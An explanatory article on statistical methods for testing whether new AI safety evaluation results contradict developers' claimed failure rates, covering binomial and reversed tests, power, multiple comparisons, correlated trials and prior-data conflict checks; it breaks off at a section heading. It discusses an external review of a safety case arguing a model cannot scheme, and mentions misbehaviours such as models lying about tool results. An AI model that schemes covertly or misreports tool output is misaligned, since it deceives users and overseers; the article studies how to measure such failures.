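# Testing Whether New Safety Evaluation Results Contradict a Developer's Prior Safety Claims

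## What does a safety claim predict, and what would contradict it?

A safety claim is a developer's statement about how often, or how badly, its AI system will fail under stated conditions of use. For example, a company may say that its chatbot helps with illegal activity in about 12 of every 100,000 replies, or that its newest model carries a very low risk of catastrophe. After the company makes the claim, outside evaluators run their own tests and millions of people start using the product. Sometimes the new results look worse than the claim led people to expect, either because the claim is wrong or because of bad luck that could occur even if it were true. Statisticians have several methods for telling these apart, all of which require a claim precise enough to imply something about the data.

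A safety claim is often part of a longer argument. A safety case, for example, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recounts that Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and that carmakers and healthcare organisations were among those that adopted them later. Interest among AI developers grew sharply around 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers left out much of the older practice when they adopted it. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, whereas AI developers tend to call a finished model safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. If they are right, an AI safety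 case depends far more on test results than an older one does, and contrary results should weaken it correspondingly more.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases could start from known failure modes and a fixed specification, while developers discover much of what an AI model can do only after training it. Safety cases for AI therefore rely more heavily on testing.

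The tests are called evaluations. An evaluator gives the system a batch of tasks or prompts, and a grader, either a person or another AI model, labels each result as a failure or not. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, separates capability evaluations, which measure what a system can do under strong prompting, from safety evaluations, which measure how it behaves when misuse or harm is at issue. Failure rates come from safety evaluations. A highly capable model can still behave well, so a score on one kind of evaluation is weak evidence about the other.

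### Turning a claim into a safety model

The claim "The system fails at most once in 10,000" can't be tested until someone turns it into a safety model, which is the probability model that the claim assumes. The model needs a population of trials (10,000 of what), a rule for deciding what counts as a failure, and a set of failure rates that are plausible under the claim.

A trial is one scored use of the system, and the population is all the uses from which the trials are drawn. Aviation engineers have a natural unit in the flight hour, and the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, American guidance on aircraft systems, covers how to calculate an average probability per flight hour. AI developers have to choose a unit. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecast how often OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. The trial was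 a single reply by the model, and the population was ChatGPT traffic between 7 and 21 days after release from users who let OpenAI use their data for model improvement. The population excluded enterprise accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so a burst of failures among enterprise customers would neither support nor contradict the forecast.

The choice of prompts can greatly change the measured failure rate. OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. On those, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers about non-violent crime 7.7% of the time. In ordinary traffic, Williams and colleagues measured the same misbehaviour in about 13 of every 100,000 replies, a rate nearly 600 times lower. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the challenging prompts but still failed in about 11 of every 100,000 ordinary replies. These figures don't conflict, because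 they describe different populations. Evaluators pick hard prompts to test a model under stress, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that this selection makes the results less informative about everyday frequency.

Along with the population comes an assumption about how trials produce failures, the sampling model. The usual one gives every trial the same probability *p* of failing and lets no trial influence another. The number of failures *K* in *n* trials then follows the binomial distribution:

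P(*K* = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* trials fail.

The rule for what counts as a failure needs as much care as the population. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, each with a written description. "Lying about tools", for instance, covers a model that misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. Another model graded only the last reply in each conversation. The team fixed the grading instructions in advance and used the same ones on the real traffic. When they compared older models, they had to recompute GPT-5's scores on the challenging prompts because the graders had changed since OpenAI first published those scores. An evaluator who tests a developer's claim with a stricter grader will find more failures even if the system is as safe as the developer said.

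A failure of a kind that the rule has no category for never enters the count, however often it happens.

### Four forms of claim

The remaining part of a safety model is the set of plausible failure rates, and here developers' claims differ a great deal in form.

A point forecast gives a single rate. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, Williams and colleagues forecast 12.0 failures per 100,000 replies and later observed 11.4. Under the binomial model, a rate of 12 per 100,000 predicts an average of 12 failures in a sample of 100,000 replies, and roughly two in three such samples will contain between 9 and 15. Counts well outside that range, in either direction, are evidence against the forecast. A point forecast is almost certainly not exactly right, and a large enough sample would reveal the error, but people want to know whether the error is big enough to matter. For this reason, Williams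 and colleagues mostly report errors as multiples, so forecasts of half and double the true rate are both off by a factor of two.

An upper bound, such as "at most 1 in 10,000", permits every rate from zero up to the limit, so only too many failures can contradict it. The test uses the limit itself, because a failure count that is too high for a rate of 1 in 10,000 is even less likely at any lower rate. A sample with no failures never contradicts an upper bound, but it gives the bound very little support if the sample is small. Williams and colleagues also registered an upper bound, predicting that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more.

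A developer can also state a probability distribution over rates, such as one in which the rate is as likely to be above 1 in 50,000 as below it and has a 10% chance of exceeding 1 in 10,000. This predicts a wider spread of counts than any single rate does, because it adds uncertainty about the rate to the variation due to chance. Either surprisingly few or surprisingly many failures can count against it. Williams and colleagues used a distribution to compute their point forecasts. They started from the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when assuming little about the rate, updated it with the *K* failures they had found in *N* simulated replies, and kept only the average, (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1). The added half keeps the forecast above zero even when the simulation produces no failures, which matters because a single failure refutes a forecast of exactly zero.

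Some safety claims are verbal grades, such as the "very low but not negligible" that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave the risk of high-stakes sabotage by its models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, endorsed that exact wording. Anthropic then raised its misalignment grade to "low" in August, as Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*. It is hard to name a result that would have contradicted the original grade. One reader may take "very low" to mean a chance of 1 in 100 a year and another 1 in a million, so an incident that astonishes the second reader may not surprise the first. "Not negligible" also allows for a catastrophe, so even that would not strictly contradict the grade. Nor can an evaluator simply run more trials to measure the risk of a catastrophe, because there is no obvious population of trials to draw from.

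A safety rating expressed in words becomes testable once someone attaches numbers to it. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness as "medium", and Samadi writes that this rating rested on thresholds the company had registered beforehand, with the model's text marginally crossing the threshold and its voice staying below it. A reader could at least ask whether the measurements fell on the side of the threshold that OpenAI reported.

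### An invented example and some vocabulary

In a hypothetical example, a developer claims that its system fails in at most 1 of every 10,000 trials. An outside evaluator runs 20,000 new trials and finds 6 failures, while the claim allows an average of at most 2. We assume for now that both sides drew their trials from the same population and used the same grader. Are 6 failures too many to be consistent with the claim?

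Answering this question requires four terms. One is the likelihood of a failure rate, which is the probability of the observed data if that rate is the true one. Six failures in 20,000 trials are more probable at a rate of 3 in 10,000 than at 1 in 10,000, so the higher rate has the higher likelihood. Likelihood is also a natural way to score forecasts, and Williams and colleagues used it in their formal tests. A forecast scored better if it had given the observed count a higher probability.

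The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the tested hypothesis is true. In the example, it is the chance that a system that fails once in 10,000 trials on average would fail 6 or more times in 20,000. When that chance is small, the developer can defend the claim only by attributing the result to unusually bad luck. The p-value is calculated by assuming the claim is true, so it can't be the probability that the claim is true, though people often misread it that way.

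Power is the probability that a test rejects a hypothesis when a specified alternative is true. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and an evaluator runs 1,000 trials and rejects the claim if any of them fails. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times the claimed limit, the evaluator will see no failures about 37% of the time, so the power is about 63%. The same rule would wrongly reject the claim about 10% of the time if the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000. A result with no failures from this test is weak evidence of safety, and readers may overestimate its strength if it is published without the power.

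A prior is a probability distribution over failure rates that someone sets before seeing the new data. The developer's distribution in the previous section, with its 10% chance of a rate above 1 in 10,000, would be a prior. Unlike a bare upper bound, it records how confident the developer was.

### What exactly the data contradict

The six failures could mean that the system fails more often than the claimed rate of 1 in 10,000. In that case, the developer should withdraw that rate or raise it.

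The six failures could also count against the developer's prior belief about the rate. A developer who gave a 10% chance to rates above the bound had allowed for a result like this, even if the bound turns out to be wrong. If another developer published the same bound but treated any higher rate as practically impossible, the failures are a prior-data conflict, because they point to rates that the prior treated as very improbable. Whatever made that developer so sure was probably mistaken, and the same mistake may well have affected other claims.

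The sampling model is the easiest of these to overlook. If all six failures came from one long conversation, or from six slight variants of one prompt, they are closer to one event than to six, and neither the rate nor the prior need be wrong. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in real traffic week by week and found that the rate often varied more within a single model's deployment than it changed when a new model replaced the old one. They caution that changes to the model's standing instructions, among other things, complicate that comparison, but a constant failure rate still looks like an approximation at best. An evaluator should check the sampling model before trusting a p-value, because errors in the model carry over into the p-value.

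### An outside review of a real safety case

Tests often stall well before anyone computes a p-value because no one has turned the claim into a safety model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest public example. Six reviewers from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and City St George's, University of London spent about four person-months on a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. The case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that its tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the necessary abilities.

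The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering in which reviewers look for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn the conclusion. They read the case independently, checked its logic step by step, and wrote three counter-cases against its main supports. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification of the main claim at the start and comments on a draft at the end.

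A safety model would have required much of what the reviewers found missing from DeepMind's case. The case covered "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not say whether the "AI model" was just the trained network or included the tools, memory and safeguards around it. The population of trials was therefore undefined. The case also had no rule for what counted as a failure, because it did not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to adopt their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind had also set no quantitative risk target, so there was no failure rate that would have counted as too high.

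One of DeepMind's premises, that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", was definite enough for a single counterexample to contradict it. Barrett and colleagues offered two: the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024, and the bad software deployment that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Only the CrowdStrike outage qualifies under the reviewers' own threshold, because the Knight Capital loss falls well short of $1 billion. Which incidents contradict even a claim this definite therefore depends on how failure is defined.

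The reviewers also compared likelihoods, asking whether DeepMind's test results were more likely if its claims were true than if they were false. They declined to publish numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked dangerous stealth in real deployment.

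Reading this as a verdict on DeepMind alone would be unfair. Barrett and colleagues call DeepMind's case unusually explicit for the field, and they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release or had meant it as research. They judged it by the standard of a release decision, which is harsh if it was only research.

Their most useful recommendation for anyone who wants to test such a case is that it should explain "what observed behavior would result in it becoming invalid". This is urgent because planning and understanding what other people believe make a model both more useful and better at scheming, so a developer is always working to strengthen abilities whose absence the safety case relies on. DeepMind had limited its case to the model's immediate successors within four months, but attached no measurable condition. Barrett and colleagues propose that a developer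 write down in advance the model version, deployment setting and capability thresholds beyond which the case no longer holds, and the events that require a reassessment, such as a model update or a sudden jump in test scores.

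## How does a frequentist test check a claimed failure rate?

In a frequentist test, the evaluator treats the true failure rate as fixed but unknown, and calculates how often results like the new ones would occur if that rate were within the claimed limit. The standard version for a count of failures is the exact one-sided binomial test. This test is enough to settle the invented example, in which the developer claims at most 1 failure in 10,000 trials and the evaluator finds 6 in 20,000.

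### The test step by step

The evaluator first states the null hypothesis, which is the hypothesis under test. Here it is the developer's claim that *p* ≤ 1/10,000, and the alternative is that *p* is higher. The evaluator also chooses a test statistic, a number calculated from the data that grows as the data fit the claim less well. Here the statistic is the number of failures, *K*.

Next the evaluator decides how often it is tolerable to reject a claim that is true. This is the error rate α, by convention 5%. Together with the number of trials it fixes the rejection region, the set of counts that will lead the evaluator to reject the claim. The region starts at the smallest count *c* for which

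P(*K* ≥ *c*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *p*₀^*j* · (1 − *p*₀)^(*n* − *j*) ≤ α, summing over *j* from *c* to *n*

where *p*₀ is the claimed limit. A system exactly at the limit fails twice on average in 20,000 trials. It fails 5 or more times with probability 0.053, which is slightly too often, and 6 or more times with probability 0.017. The rejection region is therefore 6 failures or more. The evaluator found 6, so the p-value is 0.017 and the evaluator rejects the claim at the 5% level.

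Failures come in whole numbers, so no cut-off gives an error rate of exactly 5%. This evaluator will reject a true claim at most 1.7% of the time, which is stricter than the planned 5%.

The calculation uses "6 or more" because any exact count can be improbable even when the claim is true. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials is expected to fail 200 times in 2 million, but the chance of exactly 200 failures is less than 3%. Mayo and Hand (2022), in *Statistical significance and its critics*, warn that many descriptions of significance tests get this wrong, and that a tester who rejected a hypothesis after every improbable result would very often reject true hypotheses.

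Many textbooks replace the binomial sum with a normal approximation, which can be badly wrong when failures are rare. NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, a page in the American standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a rule of thumb that the sample should be large enough for the expected number of defects to be at least 5. In the example, the expected number of failures is only 2, and the approximation would give a p-value of about 0.002, roughly seven times too small.

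Five failures would have given a p-value of 0.053, so the test would not have rejected the claim, though the evidence against it would have been nearly as strong. An evaluator should therefore publish the p-value itself, and preferably also the range of failure rates consistent with the data. Six failures in 20,000 trials rule out rates below about 1.3 in 10,000 and rates above about 5.9 in 10,000, each at the 5% level. The true rate could be barely over the limit or nearly six times it, and a developer might respond very differently in the two cases.

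### What a claim gains by surviving the test

Suppose the true rate is 3 in 10,000, three times the claimed limit. The system then fails 6 times on average in 20,000 trials, and the evaluator will see 6 or more failures only about 55% of the time. The test therefore has about 55% power against a threefold violation. Researchers often call an experiment underpowered if its power is below 80%, a convention that *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) traces to 1962. Reaching 80% here takes slightly more than 30,000 trials.

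| Trials | Failures needed to reject "at most 1 in 10,000" | Power if the true rate is 3 in 10,000 | Power if the true rate is 10 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 4% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 3 | 19% | 88% |
| 20,000 | 6 | 55% | over 99% |
| 31,000 | 7 | 82% | over 99% |

With 5,000 trials, the evaluator needs 3 failures to reject the claim. Two failures would be four times the claimed rate, but the p-value would be 0.09, so the test would not reject the claim. A system with three times the permitted failure rate would pass this test about 81% of the time. A developer could therefore truthfully announce that independent testing "found no evidence against" the claim, though readers would learn almost nothing from the announcement.

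Mayo and Hand state that passing a test is evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have found the claim's flaws, had there been any. By that standard, passing the 5,000-trial test is decent evidence that the rate is below 10 in 10,000 but poor evidence that it is below 3 in 10,000. The evaluator can use the test's power to work out which claims a pass supports.

It is easy to mistake a non-significant result for confirmation of the claimed rate. In NIST's worked example, a factory tests 200 wafers made by a new method and finds that 26 (13%) are defective, compared with at most 10% under the old method. The result isn't significant. NIST describes the hypothesis of no degradation as "validated" when the statistic stays under its threshold, but acknowledges in the next paragraph that the new process may be worse.

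*Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of how doctors compare treatments, observes that cutting the number of participants makes a non-significant result more likely without making the treatments any more alike. Similarly, a developer whose claim stands until someone contradicts it has an incentive to prefer small evaluations.

### Reversing the burden of proof

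An evaluator can remove that incentive by swapping the hypotheses. The null hypothesis becomes "the failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000", and the developer needs enough evidence to reject it. Mayo and Hand quote the statistician Stephen Senn on a precedent from drug regulation, AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine trial. The null hypothesis there was that the vaccine's efficacy was at most 30%, so the company had to show that it was higher.

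A low number of failures now supports the developer's claim, and zero failures supports it most. If a system fails at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*. This must be 5% or less for the developer to reject the null hypothesis, so *n* must be at least 29,956. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure.

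Even zero failures in the example's 20,000 trials would not have demonstrated the developer's claim, because a system exactly at the claimed limit has a 13.5% chance of that result. Any count from 0 to 5 failures would have neither contradicted nor demonstrated the claim.

The rule of three is a quick version of this calculation. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The rule comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms, which gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With no failures in 20,000 trials, the limit is about 1.5 in 10,000. Kaur calculates that with no failures on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, the limit is about 1 in 174.

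Drug-safety specialists use the rule when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulators requiring it, but also notes that the rule can, paradoxically, make a side effect nobody has observed look more common than it is. This happens because a small trial yields a high limit. The limit is a bound on how high the failure rate could be given the data, and a reader who takes it for an estimate of that rate will often be far too pessimistic.

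The reversed test can also have low power. A system that fails on average once in 100,000 trials is ten times safer than the claim requires, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 29,956 trials and so missing its certificate. If the true rate is half the limit, the developer fails to demonstrate the claim about 78% of the time. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which studies certificates for machine-learning systems, calls the chance of success "certificate availability" and shows how to compute it exactly before collecting data. A developer can raise this chance by planning a larger test that allows some failures. With about 47,400 trials and one failure allowed, the system that fails once in 100,000 passes 92% of the time.

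#### Who pays for a mistake

A test can lead to withdrawing a system that is safe enough or accepting one that isn't, and the choice of null hypothesis determines which mistake the 5% error rate limits. If the null hypothesis is the developer's claim, a true claim has at most a 5% chance of being rejected, but a test with low power can easily miss a false claim and leave the public at risk. If the null hypothesis is instead that the failure rate is at or above the limit, such a system has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, but low power can cause delays and extra testing for a developer whose system is safe enough.

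American radiation-safety rules make this choice explicit. EPA's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026) sets out the decision errors separately for each choice, calling them Scenario A and Scenario B. According to EPA (2015) guidance on surveying materials and equipment, when a survey has too little power, inspectors hold back more items that are clean enough to release under Scenario A, and release more items that are not under Scenario B. AI safety claims rarely state which choice was made, so readers have to infer from the wording which party got the benefit of the doubt.

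For a claim about severe harm, the reversed null hypothesis seems the better choice, because an unnecessary delay usually does much less harm than a dangerous release. However, it makes testing expensive. *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that a single complex agent task often costs hundreds of dollars to run. At $200 each, 30,000 of them would cost $6 million, and a limit of 1 in a million would take 100 times as many. Kaur assumes a practical ceiling of 100,000 trials and concludes that developers should stop relying on clean test results for the rarest harms and bring other kinds of evidence. Cheap single-reply trials could exceed that ceiling, but it looks generous for long agent tasks.

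#### Claims that a dangerous capability is absent

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the reversed test to negative capability claims, which are claims that a model can't do something dangerous, or can't do it often enough to matter. They work out when an evaluator may conclude that the model's true success rate at a dangerous task is below a safety threshold *p*₀, given *k* successes in *n* independent trials. They derive exact tests and power curves for any sample size. They also give a version of the test that can stop early, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

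Applying these tools to published evaluation data showed that several widely cited evaluations that reported a negative finding were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

The criticism is that the evaluations were too small to support the conclusions people drew from them, not that the models had the capabilities. An underpowered reversed test should usually leave a developer unable to claim anything. Anyone who uses such a test to report that a capability is absent has in effect gone back to the easier null hypothesis, under which the model is presumed safe until a test shows otherwise. Inferring a threshold from a policy claim takes some interpretation, so a developer could reply that it had a higher one in mind. Publishing the threshold with the result would prevent that argument.

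### When the developer's figure is itself an estimate

Developers often report a test result without promising a maximum failure rate. Suppose a developer ran 1,000 trials before release and saw no failures, and an evaluator then runs 1,000 new trials and sees 4. Whether these results conflict depends on how we interpret the developer's zero failures.

If the developer meant that the system never fails, one failure refutes the claim. If the developer used the rule of three to claim a failure rate of at most 3 in 1,000, then four failures in 1,000 trials are only weak evidence against the claim, because a system at that limit would produce four or more about 35% of the time.

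A more natural reading is that the zero is an estimate with its own sampling error, and the evaluator wants to know whether the failure rate differs between the two sets of trials. Fisher's exact test handles this case. Its null hypothesis is that both sets have the same failure rate, whatever that rate is. There were 4 failures in total, and if the null hypothesis is true, each was about equally likely to land in either set. The chance that all 4 landed in the new set is

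C(1000, 4) / C(2000, 4) ≈ 0.062

which is close to the chance of four heads in a row. So the evaluator can't reject equal rates at the 5% level, although zero against four looks like a clear deterioration. A fifth failure would have brought the p-value down to 0.031. The test is also weak. If the old system truly never failed and the new one fails 4 times in 1,000, the evaluator will get the 5 failures needed only 37% of the time.

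Comparing two measured rates takes far more data than checking one rate against a fixed limit, because both measured rates are uncertain. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model. None of the eight evaluation suites in Kaur's study is that large, and their power ranged from about 15% to 59%, with AdvBench at 23%. These figures assume a harm rate of 1%, and one of the suites measures needless refusals rather than harm, so they reflect the suites' sizes rather than their quality. Still, they suggest that chance could often explain a developer's finding, based on a few hundred prompts, that a new model is "half as harmful" as the last.

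An evaluator can get more statistical power from the same number of trials by giving both systems the same prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models question by question, because two models tend to find the same questions hard, and pairing removes some of that variation from the comparison. Suppose 10 prompts out of 1,000 make both versions fail, and another 5 make only the new version fail. Fisher's test compares 15 failures with 10 and gives a p-value of about 0.21. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired data, uses only the 5 prompts on which the versions differ. If neither version were worse, each of those 5 failures would be equally likely to come from either version, so the chance of all 5 coming from the new one would be 1 in 32, or 0.031. Pairing doesn't help when one version has zero failures and the other has four, because there are no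 shared failures.

### Testing many categories at once

Developers usually make claims about several kinds of failure at once. Williams and colleagues, for instance, forecast rates for 20 categories of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. If an evaluator checks 20 true claims using independent tests that each have a 5% error rate, the chance of rejecting at least one claim is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. For 20 copies of the running example, the chance is 28%, because each test has an actual error rate of 1.7%. In either case, an evaluator who tests every category and publishes only the worst result will often accuse a developer whose claims are all true.

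The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. With 20 categories, each p-value has to be below 0.0025 for the evaluator to reject that category's claim. In the running example, the evaluator would need 8 failures instead of 6, and power against a threefold violation would fall from 55% to about 26%. This loss is a good reason to name one or two categories of most concern in advance and leave the others out of the formal test.

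Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give corrections based on Bonferroni and on a less strict method by Simes. Simes's method tests the joint claim that all the rates are within their limits. The evaluator sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and rejects the joint claim if, for any *i*, the *i*-th smallest is at most *i* · α/*m*. Suppose two of the 20 categories each show 7 failures in 20,000 trials, with p-values of 0.0045. Both p-values are above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, but the second smallest is below 2 × 0.05/20 = 0.005, so Simes's method rejects the joint claim. The method doesn't identify which category exceeds its limit, and its limit on the rate of false rejections can fail for some patterns of dependence between the tests.

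The correction also applies under the reversed burden of proof. A developer who wants to declare each of 20 capabilities absent, with at most a 5% chance of any false declaration, needs about 59,900 clean trials per capability instead of 29,956.

Checking one category again every week as data arrive inflates the error rate for much the same reason, and calls for different methods.

### Trials that are not independent

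The calculations so far assume independent trials, and evaluations of language models routinely break that assumption. Suppose the evaluator's 20,000 trials came from 200 prompts, each given to the model 100 times. Some prompts are much more likely than others to cause a failure. Once the model has failed on a prompt, it will probably fail on that prompt again, so the repeats provide less information than new prompts would.

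Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that an equally large independent sample would give. With *m* trials per prompt it is approximately

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ

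where ρ is the within-prompt correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives an effective sample size. For 200 prompts with 100 trials each:

| Within-prompt correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 10,050 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 1,835 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 396 |
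| 1 | 100 | 200 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between responses to the same prompt can halve the effective sample size, and researchers have measured much higher correlations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how far Google's Gemini models flatter their users, collected 8,830 responses from 350 prompts and found a correlation of 0.171. The responses carried as much information as about 1,716 independent ones, so the confidence intervals should have been about 2.3 times wider. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention particular people, found a correlation of 0.258, which reduced 2,400 responses to the equivalent of about 407. Results can also be correlated across different questions that share material. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, roughly tripled after allowing for the shared passages.

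Those correlations come from fairly common behaviour, and the correlation for rare failures could be quite different. An evaluator with only 6 failures can barely estimate it. Kaur also cautions against putting the effective sample size straight into the binomial test, because the design effect describes only the variance of the counts, not their whole distribution. The better approach is a model in which every prompt has its own failure rate, such as the beta-binomial.

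This model changes the verdict in the running example. With 200 prompts, 100 trials each and a correlation of 0.1, a system exactly at the claimed limit produces 6 or more failures about 12% of the time, compared with 1.7% if the trials were independent, so a false accusation is more likely. A clean result is also less reassuring, because the same system has a 63% chance of getting through all 20,000 trials with no failures, up from 13.5%.

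The evaluator can avoid estimating the correlation by counting the prompts that produced any failure, ignoring how many times each one failed. If the average failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, a randomly chosen prompt has at most a 1% chance of producing a failure in 100 trials, however strongly its trials are correlated. The evaluator should then see at most 2 such prompts among 200, on average. If the 6 failures came from 6 different prompts, the p-value is at most 0.016, and the case against the developer is as strong as before. If they all came from one prompt, the evaluator has no case. This check requires the prompts to be independent draws, so close paraphrases should count as one prompt. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a study of unsupported claims by models with access to tools, takes a similar precaution by reporting its results a second time with each prompt template counted once.

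Outside readers can seldom make such a check, because developers don't publish enough detail. Kaur examined nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none with the information needed to judge whether the trials were independent. For example, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts to its model Claude 2 had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. The prompt counts give a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. Users, however, face the failure rate per response, which nobody can calculate from the published figures.

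Trials are hardest to count in red-teaming, where an expert tries to make the model misbehave and adapts each attempt to the model's last reply. Kaur argues that a hundred such attempts count as one trial because each depends on the ones before it. To get a second trial, another expert has to start from scratch.

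## How does a prior-data conflict check work?

A prior-data conflict check measures how surprising the new results are, given everything the developer believed about the failure rate beforehand, including how sure it was. The binomial test compares new failures with a limit and doesn't account for that confidence. Suppose two developers both expect 1 failure in every 10,000 trials, one after a short pilot and the other after years of testing. Six failures in 20,000 trials should surprise the second developer more.

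### Box's check of the whole model

The idea of judging a Bayesian model by its predictions owes much to Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*. A Bayesian model consists of a prior π(*p*) over failure rates *p* and a sampling model P(*y* | *p*) for the results *y*. Their product is the joint distribution of the rate and the results, and it can also be factored the other way round:

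P(*y* | *p*) · π(*p*) = π(*p* | *y*) · *m*(*y*)

Here π(*p* | *y*) is the posterior, the distribution over failure rates after seeing the results. The other factor, *m*(*y*), is the prior predictive distribution:

*m*(*y*) = ∫ P(*y* | *p*) · π(*p*) d*p*

It averages the sampling model's predictions over all failure rates, giving each rate the weight it has in the prior. The evaluator can compute it before running a single trial. Once the actual results *y*₀ arrive, the check is the probability that results *Y* drawn from *m* would be no more probable than the ones observed:

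Pr( *m*(*Y*) ≤ *m*(*y*₀) )

A small value means that these results were very improbable under the developer's model. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, argues that the posterior can't show this, because it describes the failure rate assuming that the model is adequate.

A small value of *m* is evidence that the prior or the sampling model is wrong, because *m* depends on both. Six failures may be improbable because the developer's prior was too optimistic, or because they all came from one bad conversation and the sampling model wrongly treats them as independent.

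Box's check can also give a misleading result if the evaluator applies it to the full record of which trials failed. Suppose the prior is uniform, meaning all failure rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible, and exactly half of the 20,000 trials fail. Those failures could occur in an enormous number of orders, so each order is extremely improbable, and the check gives a probability of 1 in 20,001. This would indicate a drastic failure of the model, even though a failure rate of one half was as plausible as any other under the prior.

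### Checking the sampling model first

Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, avoid both problems by reducing the data to a minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary that keeps all the information about the failure rate. For independent trials with a constant rate, this is simply the number of failures. The joint distribution then splits into three factors:

joint distribution of *p* and *s* = P(*s* | *k*) · *m*(*k*) · π(*p* | *k*)

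In this formula, *s* is the complete record of the trials and *k* is the number of failures in it. P(*s* | *k*) is the probability of that record given *k* failures, *m*(*k*) is the prior predictive probability of *k* failures, and π(*p* | *k*) is the posterior. Evans and Moshonov use P(*s* | *k*) to check the sampling model, *m*(*k*) to check the prior, and the posterior to estimate the failure rate *p*.

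The factor P(*s* | *k*) doesn't depend on the prior or the failure rate. If 6 of 20,000 independent trials fail, every arrangement of the 6 failures is equally likely. If the trials again come from 200 prompts with 100 trials each, two or more of the failures will share a prompt about 7% of the time, but three or more will share one about once in 2,000 times. An evaluator who finds three failures on one prompt therefore has good reason to doubt that the trials are independent, whatever the developer believed about the rate.

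If the sampling model fails this check, Evans and Moshonov see no sense in testing the prior. The evaluator should first repair the model, for example by giving each prompt its own failure rate. Passing the check is less informative, because six failures are too few to reveal mild dependence.

If the sampling model survives, the evaluator computes

*M*( *m*(*K*) ≤ *m*(*k*₀) )

where *k*₀ is the observed number of failures, *K* is a number of failures drawn from the prior predictive distribution, and *M* denotes probability under that distribution. In words, the evaluator adds up the prior predictive probabilities of every count that was no more probable than the one observed. The result is a p-value whose tested hypothesis is the developer's prior, with the sampling model taken as correct.

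### Six failures and two developers

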